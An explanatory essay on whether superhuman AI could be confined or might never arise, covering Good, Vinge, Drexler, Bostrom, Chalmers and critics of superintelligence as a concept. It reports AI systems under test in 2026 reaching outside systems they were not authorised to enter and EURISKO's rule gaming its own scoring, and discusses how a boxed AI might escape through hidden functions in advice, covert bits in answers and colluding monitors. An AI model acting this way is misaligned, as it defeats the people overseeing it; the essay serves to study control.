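# Futures in which superhuman intelligence is confined or never arises

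## The singularity argument and the ways it might not come true

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people take over technical progress, and beyond which human forecasts fail. Most of the argument that such a point is coming was supplied by the British mathematician I. J. Good and the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In the 1950s and 1960s, Good described how a machine that designs better machines might start a runaway process, which he called an "intelligence explosion". Vinge popularised the name "singularity" for the result and, in 1993, predicted when it would happen. Both were writing about superhuman intelligence, meaning ability that far exceeds that of the best people in nearly all intellectual tasks.

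The forecast could be wrong in several ways. People might build a machine with superhuman intelligence but keep it confined, or they might decide not to build one. Such a machine might be impossible to build, or machines might improve for a while and then level off. The phrase "more intelligent than a person" might also not refer to any single property. Each possibility conflicts with a different step of the argument, so it helps to list the steps separately.

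### Good's argument

Good reached the idea in stages. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine could design an even better one, an "explosion" would clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result would be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled things, so he thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

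Three years later Good (1962) sketched a route to superhuman machine intelligence. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage to that cost. Its makers could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. The sketch assumes that the range of human intelligence is narrow. If going from an ordinary mind to Newton's adds little to the cost, going past Newton's presumably adds little too.

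Later writers took up the version of the argument in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good opened by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, and guessed that the first one would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. In the central passage, quoted at length in Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good counted the design of machines among those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design a successor superior to itself. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and machines would soon be far more intelligent than people. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the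 twentieth century.

All this takes Good only a few sentences, and he leaves some of the premises unspoken. With those filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It makes sense to rank a machine above every person in intellectual ability as a whole.
2. People are able to build a machine that ranks above them.
3. People will in fact build one.
4. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine will do it better than people can.
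5. The machines it designs will be better designers in their turn, and the gains will continue for many rounds before they run out.

The premises imply an intelligence explosion. Good states the fourth premise, offers the third as a probability, and builds the first into his definition. He argues for the fifth most hastily, moving from what the machine *could* design to what *would* then happen. He doesn't address whether each round of improvement might be harder than the last, or whether the machine's owners would set it to that work.

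Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The intelligence explosion does not depend on this condition, and Good left open whether the machine would be docile.

### Vinge's essay

In his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge dated his first printed piece on the singularity to the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. Ten years later, he presented a fuller essay at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He used "singularity" to mean a point at which people must discard their existing models of the world because a new reality rules. The mathematician Stan Ulam had earlier recalled John von Neumann speaking in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. But von Neumann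 seemed to Vinge to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The interfaces between computers and people might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

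The first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on hardware's steady improvement over the previous decades. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He acknowledged that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. As of October 2026, about four years of that window remain.

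Vinge saw the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as a further reason for confidence that it would arise. He thought it very likely that the route through interfaces and networks, which he called intelligence amplification, was much easier than AI alone, because the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings. If he was right, superhuman intelligence could still arise even if AI research failed or the law restricted only AI.

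He expected sudden change because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can simulate possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind able to run such simulations at far higher speed would be roughly as far ahead of us as we are of other animals. It would use some of that speed to create still more intelligent minds on a still shorter timescale, which is the process Good described.

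Vinge then drew a distinction that is missing from Good's definition. *Weak superhumanity* is a human kind of mind that runs much faster. In his example, the mind thinks a million times faster than its keepers, so one of their days gives it more than 2,700 years of thinking. *Strong superhumanity* is a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. If not, speed alone doesn't turn one kind of mind into another, and a very fast human mind might still be a human mind. Vinge found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but he thought it a better guide to the world after a singularity than the weak kind, which most speculation of the time relied on.

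He also took a position on the question of control. A machine of the sort Good described would no more be humankind's tool, he wrote, than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This amounts to a sixth premise:

6. People will not be able to keep such machines within limits that people set.

The first five premises give an intelligence explosion. Vinge needs the sixth for his larger claim, that the human era ends shortly afterwards.

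### Which premise each alternative denies

| Future | Premise denied |
|---|---|
| People build superhuman intelligence and confine it | That people cannot keep such machines within limits (6) |
| People decline to build it | That people will build one (3) |
| Nobody can build it, or improvement levels off | That people are able to build one (2), or that the gains continue for many rounds (5) |
| "More intelligent" has no single meaning | That one can rank a machine above every person overall (1) |

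The fourth premise is not in the table. Anyone who accepts the first premise will find the fourth hard to reject, because a machine that is better than people at all intellectual work is by definition better at design.

Vinge's essay discusses three of these futures. The nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming but argued that physical barriers or built-in rules would let people examine and use their results safely. Vinge called this "Drexlerian confinement" and judged it impractical. He also thought competition would defeat any attempt to prohibit such machines. Finally, he allowed that the singularity might never happen and tried to imagine what the symptoms of that would be.

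Vinge did not consider that the notion of superhuman intelligence might itself be at fault. Someone who expects confinement, a ban or a technical ceiling accepts that the term names something definite, and disagrees with him about what will become of it. Someone who rejects that premise thinks a machine may far outdo people at some tasks and trail them at others, and that there may be no further fact about which is more intelligent overall. This view is compatible with very capable machines, but it means that the question "will superhuman intelligence arrive?" has no single answer until somebody specifies the abilities in question.

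The futures in the table can also overlap. If people build a superhuman machine but its successors are barely better than it is, there is no explosion. Its owners still have to control it, though its abilities stay roughly the same while they work out how. Confinement can also affect whether an explosion happens, because whoever controls the machine's channels to the world may also decide whether it gets to design a successor. A ban lasts only until somebody breaks or repeals it, so it may postpone superhuman intelligence without ruling it out.

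### The 1998 discussion and Yudkowsky's list

Many of the objections to the argument first appeared together in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any part of it critically, so for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998) he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could then join the discussion from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in using technology to overcome human limits. Hanson had invited Good and Drexler, but neither was among the thirteen. The exchange later appeared in an anthology, *The Transhumanist Reader*, under the names of Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013).

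In a selection of emails by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the disagreement soon turned to whether faster thinking brings faster progress. Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years although human brains had not become faster, and that computers had become enormously faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney replied that the world might still have too little computing power for the effect to show. Damien Sullivan questioned the notion of the superhuman, arguing that companies and markets already produce things no single mind can grasp, so in that sense the singularity had already happened.

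Vinge responded by reducing his claim to two points: superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome of continued technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress less understandable than those of the past. Hanson was disappointed. As far as he could tell, Vinge now meant little more than that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and the concept no longer included Vinge's strong opinions about how soon and how fast. Vinge did rank the possibilities, while warning that it was foolish to bet. He put a very abrupt transition, arising from finely distributed computing, first, and a future with no singularity second, because people never learn to manage the complexity of their software.

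Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, was one of the thirteen. His longer follow-up, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), lists sixteen "Zone Barriers" and gives a rough verdict on the plausibility of each. The name comes from Vinge's fiction, in which superhuman thought is possible only at the fringes of the galaxy. Most of the entries are reasons why superintelligences, once they exist, might leave human life much as it is. For example, they might depart for a more hospitable universe, or conclude that no goal has any value and stop acting. Only a few entries describe a singularity that stalls or is delayed.

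The most developed of these is the bottleneck. Yudkowsky pictured an AI that rewrites its own program. Each gain in intelligence lets it make its code more efficient, which in turn makes it more intelligent. If the gains in efficiency shrink towards nothing, the process stops, and it could stop at almost any level. He was partly replying to the philosopher Max More, who was sure that machines would reach human level but doubted that they would leap straight from there to something drastically superior. Yudkowsky conceded more than once that More could be right, but in the list he rated bottlenecks only "slightly plausible" and an absolute upper limit to intelligence "not plausible".

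Two more entries involve deliberate delay. In one, all of humanity upgrades itself at the same pace, and the next stage takes at least a thousand years of subjective time. Yudkowsky expected cheaters to break the arrangement. In the other, whoever first masters advanced nanotechnology confiscates everyone else's advanced technology and declares a thousand-year pause. He called both "very slightly plausible". No entry has people confining a superintelligence. The closest is one in which it keeps the goals people programmed into it, which he thought totally improbable and so dangerous that nobody should try it.

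### Kinds of evidence

These verdicts were educated guesses, as Yudkowsky said of his own, and the premises call for different sorts of evidence. Engineering arguments, and sometimes proofs, can address whether people could confine a superhuman machine and still get useful work from it, though a proof holds only for systems that meet its assumptions. Conceptual analysis can show whether "more intelligent" is well defined, but not what people will manage to build. Mathematics and physics set outer limits, which may be far above human ability. Economic models specify the conditions under which each improvement would help produce the next, and records of past research give a rough idea of whether those conditions hold. Tests of AI systems measure how today's machines perform on chosen tasks, and any conclusion about all intellectual work has to be inferred. The history of attempts to restrain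 other technologies is evidence about whether people would hold back from this one, to the extent that the cases are alike. Surveys record what experts believe, and AI experts have predicted advances both too early and too late. Scenarios are useful for checking whether an imagined future is coherent, but a coherent future may still be unlikely.

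## Drexler's proposals for confining superhuman AI, and the objections

Vinge cited a single book, Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), for "Drexlerian confinement", whether by physical barriers or by built-in rules. The book is mostly about nanotechnology. Drexler expected engineers to build assemblers, molecular machines that put other things together atom by atom, and he worried about replicators, machines of this kind that copy themselves. One chapter covers AI alone, and two more, on dangers and on strategy, cover both AI and these devices. Drexler proposed different safeguards for AI and for replicators, but Vinge combined them in his summary.

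### What Drexler proposed in 1986

Drexler was mainly interested in AI that could do engineering. He distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds, and he thought an automated engineer might be easier to build than a machine that could pass for human in conversation. His example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat and others at Stanford University that varied and tested its own rules of thumb. For a tournament in 1981, Lenat gave it the rules of a naval war game and a simulator. The program designed and tested fleets all night, and in the morning Lenat discarded the poor designs and guided the program. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the result. Their fleet won every round, and a very different one won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Drexler thought engineers in general would come to work this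 way, and would eventually do little more than state goals and sort through good solutions.

Drexler estimated that a brainlike electronic device would run about a million times as fast as a brain, because electronic parts respond much more quickly than neurons. He imagined a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, drawing fifteen megawatts and cooled by a torrent of water, that did a year of a human engineer's work every ten seconds. He also expected AI systems to build better AI systems, with effects "hard to anticipate", and thought they might gain enough knowledge and power to displace people. He therefore accepted most of the singularity argument but disagreed with Vinge about whether people could stay in charge.

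He thought they could because of redundancy. He gave the example of a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year at random and takes a day to replace. With only five, the bridge falls within months. With six, it falls only if two break on the same day, and Drexler put its expected life at about ten years. With ten, six must break on the same day, and he put it at over ten million years. The web edition carries a note that a reader found a problem with this arithmetic. With ten cables, the bridge should in fact last about thirty billion years, because there are 210 ways to choose six cables from ten, and any given six have a (1/365)⁶ chance of all breaking on a given day.

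All this assumes that the cables fail independently. If a storm that snaps every cable at once comes once a century, the bridge will last about a hundred years on average, whether it has ten cables or fifty. Drexler knew about this problem and proposed "design diversity" as a remedy. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, had shown that several programmers could solve the same problem separately and have their programs vote on the answer. This guards against a mistake in any one program, but it multiplies the cost of writing and running the software.

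Drexler thought the same principle would make AI trustworthy. An advanced system would have many parts, each more specialised and less intelligent than the whole. Some would make shaky guesses and others would discard the bad ones. Parts that rejected actions on ethical grounds would amount to a conscience. Whole systems would check and balance one another, much like the branches of a government. A note at the back of the book adds that not every AI system has to be trustworthy, as long as some are and they help people plan precautions against the rest. Drexler also described a system he was developing with Mark Miller, in which many simple programs, written by many people, would sell one another services, such as suggesting a change to a design or analysing it. His later work on AI builds on this picture.

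Later in the same chapter, Drexler describes the sealed laboratory, which is for assemblers. It would be a thumb-sized computer accessory with a work space no wider than a human hair, surrounded by layers of sensors, a charge of metal and oxidiser, and a thick shell of diamond composite. Any attempt to break in or out would set off the charge and burn the contents. The user would steer molecular arms from a screen, and only information would leave the device. People could design whatever they liked inside, even voracious replicators. After a public review of a design's safety, they could have it made outside by "limited assemblers", which build only what they are programmed to build.

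Vinge's attribution is therefore about half right. Drexler hoped to build something like rules into AI, since he wrote of an artificial conscience and of making thinking machines "law-abiding citizens". But he did not propose sealing an AI in a box, and his reasons for trusting the sealed laboratory don't apply to an AI. He thought simple replicators would be easy to contain because they have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. He also warned that no fixed wall would hold against "large-scale, organized malice".

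The two kinds of box also differ in what they let out. A description of a replicator is harmless until somebody builds the replicator, which leaves time for a review, whereas an AI's answers can do harm as soon as somebody believes them. Physical confinement of AI is still worth examining because later writers took it seriously, but it is closer to Vinge's reconstruction than to anything in Drexler's book.

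### Vinge's two objections

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge argues against physical barriers by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. Drexler expected the same difference in speed. Vinge writes that the prisoner would need only "a period of years" to come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. A year of the prisoner's thought takes 32 seconds of the masters' time, so those years would pass in minutes for them.

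In Vinge's original wording, the machine can escape through its "advice" without any flaw in its confinement. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version of the essay that *Whole Earth Review* printed later the same year, says only that the prisoner would find "a way to escape", which suggests such a flaw. In the original, the masters follow the machine's advice because they built it to advise them, and something they do as a result lets it out. If they ask for a better cooling system, for example, the plans might include a part with a second function that nobody outside understands. Stronger confinement doesn't prevent this, because the masters take the plans out themselves.

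Drexler drew the opposite conclusion from the same speed, writing that a machine that thinks a million times faster than people has more time for second thoughts. This is reassuring only if the machine uses that time to consider whether it is behaving well. Speed helps a machine do whatever it is already disposed to do, so we can't infer from its speed whether we will need to confine it.

Speed also helps a prisoner only so far, because it gives time to think but no new facts. A master who takes a minute to type a question leaves the prisoner waiting for almost two years, and the prisoner may learn little from the question about the building, the staff or their habits. The masters could run the machine more slowly, or restart it from the same state for each question so that it never has thousands of years to plan. These measures would weaken the objection to confining a weakly superhuman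 mind, one that is merely fast. They would do less to contain a strongly superhuman mind, one that is better in kind, because it might give a single answer that people could not check however long they took.

Vinge's second objection was to building rules into the machine, like those Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his fiction. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would lead people to favour the more dangerous models.

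This objection makes two claims: that safety rules make a machine less capable, and that buyers and governments won't accept the loss. The first is probably true of some rules and false of others. A rule against acting without permission slows a machine down, but a rule against deceiving its owner makes it a better product, at least for the owner. Drexler partly conceded the objection in advance, writing that redundant systems are heavier, bulkier, more expensive and less efficient. He wanted the democracies to keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", and feared that they might panic if they thought they were losing. He also wrote that with advanced AI a lag of a single day could be fatal. If so, the democracies may find it hard to recognise a comfortable lead, let alone keep one.

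### How much can a confined system tell people?

Vinge's story of the helpful adviser raises the question of whether people could close the data link altogether. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered creating AI inside a simulated world and letting no information pass between that world and ours. He concluded that a fully "leakproof" singularity of this kind is impossible, or at least pointless. If no information leaked out, the people outside could not even learn what had happened. Once they looked in, information would leak out, and a sufficiently intelligent system might use it to influence them. Chalmers still thought a simulated world was a safer place to begin than the real one, since people could study the systems there before deciding whether to interact with them further.

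A confinement scheme therefore has to specify how much a system may send out and in what form. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the "oracle", a system that only answers questions. Its operators could limit its answers to yes or no, or put the same question to several oracles with different designs and compare the answers, a form of the redundancy Drexler proposed. But Bostrom did not think a system would be safe merely because its job was to answer questions. An oracle whose goal is to give correct answers might have reason to seize more computers to work them out. Even an oracle that behaves perfectly would give great power to whoever gets to ask the questions.

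A system restricted to yes or no can choose between two messages with one answer, and among about a million with twenty. Plans for a machine may contain the equivalent of millions of such answers, which leaves plenty of room for something the reader won't notice. Longer outputs also tend to be more useful, so limiting their length for safety means losing some of the benefits, as Chalmers's argument would suggest.

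Longer answers are not always harder to check, though. If a system writes out every step of a proof in a formal language, a short and simple program can check it. If the proof passes, the theorem is true whatever the system intended, although the reader might still worry about why it chose to prove that one. A one-bit answer, such as "Yes, you can trust the new design," may be impossible to check. Confinement looks most promising for mathematics and software that people can verify mechanically, and least promising for advice about politics or strategy, where people would have to trust the system.

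### Can any procedure tell whether a program will do harm?

A more ambitious approach is to let the system act freely unless its next step would be harmful. This requires a way to recognise harmful programs before they run. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), argued that no procedure can do this for every program. Their proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result about the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

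Turing's result has a short proof. Suppose a procedure could solve the halting problem. Somebody could then use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. The contrary program then does the opposite, looping for ever if that program would stop and stopping if it would run for ever. Given its own text, the contrary program would stop if it runs for ever and run for ever if it stops. This is a contradiction, so no such procedure can exist.

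Alfonseca and colleagues reduced the question of harm to this one. In outline, the argument goes:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly says whether running the program on that input would harm people.
2. Pick any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in a way that can't affect anybody, and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
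3. The new program harms people if T stops on I. If T runs for ever, it never reaches the harmful part.
4. Ask Harm about the new program. Its answer reveals whether T stops on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. No procedure can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

So no procedure can stop every harmful program while letting every harmless one run. The authors thought this mattered for superintelligence because they assumed that such a system could run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world.

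The proof is correct, but it shows less than the title suggests. It applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle one could watch it until it stopped or repeated a state. This is impractical, because a memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The obstacle for real machines is therefore the size of the task.

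A more important limitation is that the theorem rules out only a single procedure that judges every program correctly. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe in some specified respect, and programmers routinely prove things about particular programs. Builders could therefore agree to run only programs that come with a proof of good behaviour. This rule would never admit a program that lacks the required property, but it would reject some harmless programs whose safety nobody has managed to prove, and the theorem implies that this is unavoidable.

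Builders can also avoid having to predict what the program will do. If the computer cuts off every program after a million steps, the program is certain to stop, whatever it contains. A well-made box similarly limits what can come out of it. One might prove that a surrounding program passes on only a single yes or no, without understanding the AI that produces the answer.

That leaves much that nobody knows how to prove. Harm is not a mathematical property of a program, so to prove a program harmless, somebody would first have to define harm and describe how the program's output would affect the world. Proving that a system can send messages only through one channel is much easier than proving that the messages won't mislead their reader. And today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on enormous tables of numbers set by training, so there is no human-written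 plan to reason about. The programs that people can prove safe may be too limited to be superhuman. The theorem doesn't settle whether they are, and Vinge's worry about advice remains even if the confinement is proven secure.

### Drexler's later position

Drexler returned to the subject three decades after his book, when there were many AI systems, some of them better than people at particular tasks. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk given in London, Drexler (2018) argued that people should use this evidence to rethink how superintelligent AI is likely to emerge and function. A long technical report with the same main title followed in 2019. It describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task. One of these services is developing new services. On this account, general ability belongs to the collection, and AI research can speed itself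 up without any single machine rewriting itself.

A shorter statement is Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), which he edited from a summary of his earlier articles by the language model Claude. It opens with the claim that intelligence is "a resource, not an entity". This slogan isn't very clear, but there are two clearer arguments behind it.

Drexler's first argument is that learning and doing are separate in machines. People learn as they act, but developers usually train a model, freeze it and then put it to work, so it can perform a task without changing itself. The second argument is that every intelligence people have known arose by evolution, and organisms that didn't preserve themselves left no descendants. Developers select AI models for how well they do tasks, and a model's own survival is not part of the training objective. Drexler therefore argued that people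 should not assume a highly capable machine will have a basic drive to survive.

This is a reply to the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that a system with almost any open-ended goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down, because both help it achieve the goal. Drexler accepted that such analyses are often correct on their own assumptions, but he disputed that high capability requires open-ended goals. A system that has to finish a particular job by Friday within a budget has much less use for unlimited resources, and it does better if it uses fewer.

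He then proposed to organise AI as people already organise large undertakings. Competing systems would draw up plans and criticise one another's. People would choose among the plans, with advice from other systems. Specialised systems would each carry out part of the plan with limited authority and resources, while others monitored the results so that people could revise the plan. He cited the Moon landings as an example in which no single person understood everything and no unified agent was in control.

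This is still confinement in the broad sense, because the systems act on the world only through channels that people control, but it no longer depends on isolating one mind. The keepers in Vinge's story depend on the honesty of a single adviser. In Drexler's scheme, a bad plan has to get past rival planners, critics and monitors before anybody acts on it, so he could say that trust comes from the structure and that no single component is critical. In this respect the proposal is much closer to *Engines of Creation* than Vinge's label was.

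### An example: a flood barrier

Suppose a city on an estuary wants a barrier against storm surges, and AI systems have become far better engineers than any human. The city council decides that the barrier must withstand a surge expected once in a thousand years, let ships through, and cost no more than a set amount.

Three planning systems from different developers each submit a design, which completes their task. Critic systems then look for faults, and the city scores them on the faults they find that tests confirm. One critic reports that the first design would trap silt and block the shipping channel within twenty years. The council's engineers check that claim in a simulator that none of the planners built, and the simulation supports it. The planner revises its design. The council compares the three designs, asks its advisers what each would cost to maintain, and picks the second,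 though it could have rejected them all.

Construction is divided in the same way. One system produces drawings for the foundations but can't order materials. Another orders steel up to a fixed amount. A third compares readings from the site with the plan's predictions. When it finds the seabed softer than expected, it reports this to the engineers, who stop work on that section and ask for a new foundation design. No system has the standing goal of getting the barrier built whatever happens, so none has much reason to resist when the engineers stop the work.

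The proposal is attractive because the barrier might be better than anything people could have designed, even though the people involved do only what councils and engineers do now. The example also shows the proposal's weaknesses. All three planners may have learned from the same faulty survey of the estuary. The council may not understand the dispute over the designs and may side with the more persuasive adviser. Or a neighbouring city may get its barrier first by having a single AI agent do all the planning, ordering and supervision.

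### Would agents win anyway?

The writer Gwern Branwen updated Vinge's objection to rules in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argues that a system that acts for itself is worth more than a tool that waits for a person to approve and carry out each suggestion. It may also become more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think. Companies that restrict themselves to tools would then have less valuable and less intelligent systems than their competitors.

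Drexler replied that AI development is already moving in the direction he proposed. Developers increasingly build systems out of many components, and the workflows they call "agentic" organise work on particular tasks. He also held that more intelligent components perform every role in his scheme better, so people need not sacrifice capability to keep control.

Part of this disagreement is about what the word "agent" means. If an agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, then many of the workflows that Drexler counts in his favour contain agents. His case allows for them as long as their goals are bounded, somebody else sets the bounds, and the system stays within them. The more demanding versions of the competitive argument have to show that an agent with an open-ended goal outcompetes one with a large but finite job, which is harder.

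Waiting for human approval is a more serious drawback. Drexler estimated in 1986 that a machine could do an engineer-year of work in ten seconds. At that rate, a design that needs a thousand engineer-years would take a little under three hours, and a one-day review by people would make the whole job take nearly ten times as long. A rival that skipped the review could go through nine or ten rounds of design in the same time. But if the design were for a flood barrier that takes five years to build, a day's review would add well under a thousandth to the schedule, and a mistake would be very expensive, so hardly anybody would skip it.

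The pressure to drop human choice should therefore vary greatly with the kind of work. It is weak where construction, experiments or legal permission take most of the time, and strong in software, trading, cyber defence and AI research, where one cycle of work can follow another almost at once. This is a difficulty for Drexler, because an intelligence explosion would take place in AI research. He answered in his 2019 report that people can direct research without taking part in every step, much as a manager sets goals for a laboratory and looks at the results. This is surely right up to a point, but the faster the work goes between reviews, the less of it the reviewers will understand.

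Giving an AI system a bounded task also does not guarantee that it will stay within its limits, because breaking a rule may still make the task easier to finish. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI systems under test had reached outside computer systems they were not authorised to enter, and both companies paused some of their work afterwards. Drexler's limits on authority and resources must therefore be enforced, which raises the old questions about confinement again, although there may be much less to contain in each component. Drexler listed gaming of the stated objective and deception by models among the real risks that remain, and called them problems of engineering and governance. The incidents are consistent with that description, but they suggest that the engineering is unfinished.

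Drexler's account also does not show that people will adopt the arrangement. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* is explicitly an analysis of options, and Drexler declined to give odds. He allowed that somebody may build a unified, goal-pursuing agent. His account is enough to answer Vinge's claim that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", since one workable design would refute it. But as a forecast it leaves out the difficult part, which is what happens to careful builders when others are less careful. Since 1986 he has given roughly the same answer to that problem, which is that the careful builders should use their own AI to build strong defences. That works only if they are not too far behind when they need those defences.

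### Could the components collude?

Even if everyone adopts the scheme, it fails when the planners, critics and monitors collude against the people they serve. For example, a critic might notice a hidden flaw and not report it. Drexler answered that collusion requires cooperation towards a shared, improper goal, and that designers can discourage this by giving the systems adversarial roles, training them differently and restricting what they can communicate to one another. In the 2019 report he added that collusion becomes harder as the number of systems grows and as their abilities, tasks and histories diverge, since one system that refuses to collude can expose the others.

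This seems a good answer to the idea that machines would band together out of solidarity. There is no obvious reason why a program that checks foundations should side with the program that drew them just because both are programs. But components can fail together without agreeing to, as in the earlier calculation about bridge cables. Suppose five critics examine a design, and each has a one-in-ten chance of missing a given flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times. But if one flaw in twenty is invisible to all of them because they learned from similar data, at least 5 per cent of flaws will get through, and adding more critics of the same sort won't catch them.

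Drexler describes the present state of AI as a pool of diverse models, copied across many machines into thousands of roles. The diversity supports his case that the systems would be independent, but the copying weakens it, because copies of one model share any flaws from their training even when their instructions differ. A developer who wants real independence would have to pay for separately built systems, perhaps from competitors. Drexler identified this cost of design diversity in 1986, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to avoid it.

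Scoring the components creates a different difficulty, which appeared early on in Lenat's program EURISKO. The program rated its own rules of thumb by how much they contributed to its discoveries. One rule, which the program itself had generated, reached the highest possible rating by listing itself as co-discoverer of every valuable new idea. It spread because the scoring rewarded it, and Lenat had to add further rules to weed out others like it. A critic rewarded for the number of faults it reports may likewise learn to report impressive faults that don't matter. Lenat could recognise what his program's rule was doing, but people scoring superhuman critics might not be able to detect similar behaviour.

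Much therefore depends on whether people can judge a dispute between systems more able than themselves. Sometimes they can, because confirming a fault is often easier than finding one. A council that could never have designed the barrier can still watch a simulation in which silt fills the channel, and it can ask for a physical model if it doubts the simulation. But the planner and the critic may disagree about something that nobody can test before the barrier is built, and the council will then have to judge them by their past accuracy.

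## Whether superhuman intelligence is a coherent notion

Vinge and Drexler disagreed about whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves, but both assumed that a machine could be "more intelligent" than a person. Critics have questioned this in four ways. Some hold that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so nothing can have more of it. Others hold that it exists only within a body, a culture and an environment, so nobody can raise intelligence on its own. A few think humans can already understand anything that any mind could. And some call "general intelligence" a confusion, because people are specialists. Writers often treat these claims as one, although some conflict and most would leave an intelligence explosion possible.

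In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticize, among other targets, the definition in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". Good had required his ultraintelligent machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, but somebody still has to decide which domains are of interest. He also distinguished a machine that matches one person from one that matches the combined ability of humanity, a distinction missing from Good's definition.

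### Intelligence as many abilities

Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, Hanson doubted that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with each unable to understand those well above it. He thought this picture ignored what computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour had found about the many ways minds differ. He still expected many possible minds to be much more capable than ours on many dimensions, and objected only to the idea that we would be unable to understand them.

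Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, drew a much stronger conclusion in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website The Technium (2017). Because intelligence has many dimensions, he wrote, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Much of his evidence comes from animals. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other respects. Kelly expected engineers to invent kinds of thinking that don't exist in nature, as they invented propellers and fixed wings instead of copying birds. He thought the new minds would be useful because they were different from ours, and he saw no sense in calling them higher.

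Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point about measurement more carefully. Suppose somebody lists every type of mental task, weights each one, and combines a system's scores into one number. The system might score 3.56 on one formula, but another formula that is about equally plausible would give a very different result. They therefore treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and deny that anyone can reduce it to a single number without making arbitrary choices.

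They seem to be right about the number, but Kelly's conclusion does not follow. Imagine that examiners score three systems out of ten on two tasks:

| System | Proving theorems | Diagnosing illness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

Whether A or B is more intelligent depends on how much each task counts. If theorems have weight *w* and diagnosis has weight 1 − *w*, A's total is 5 − 2*w* and B's is 3 + 2*w*, so A leads when *w* is below one half and B leads when it is above. But C's total is always 6, and neither A nor B can score more than 5 for any *w* between 0 and 1, so C beats both however the examiners weight the tasks.

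So Good's definition needs no single scale, only that a machine beat every person at each task taken separately. This makes sense even if most pairs of minds can't be ranked. The example also partly answers the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, an exchange about the prospects of AI, he objected that "smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it doesn't say what "smarter" means. But "better at proving theorems" has a meaning without any general notion of smartness.

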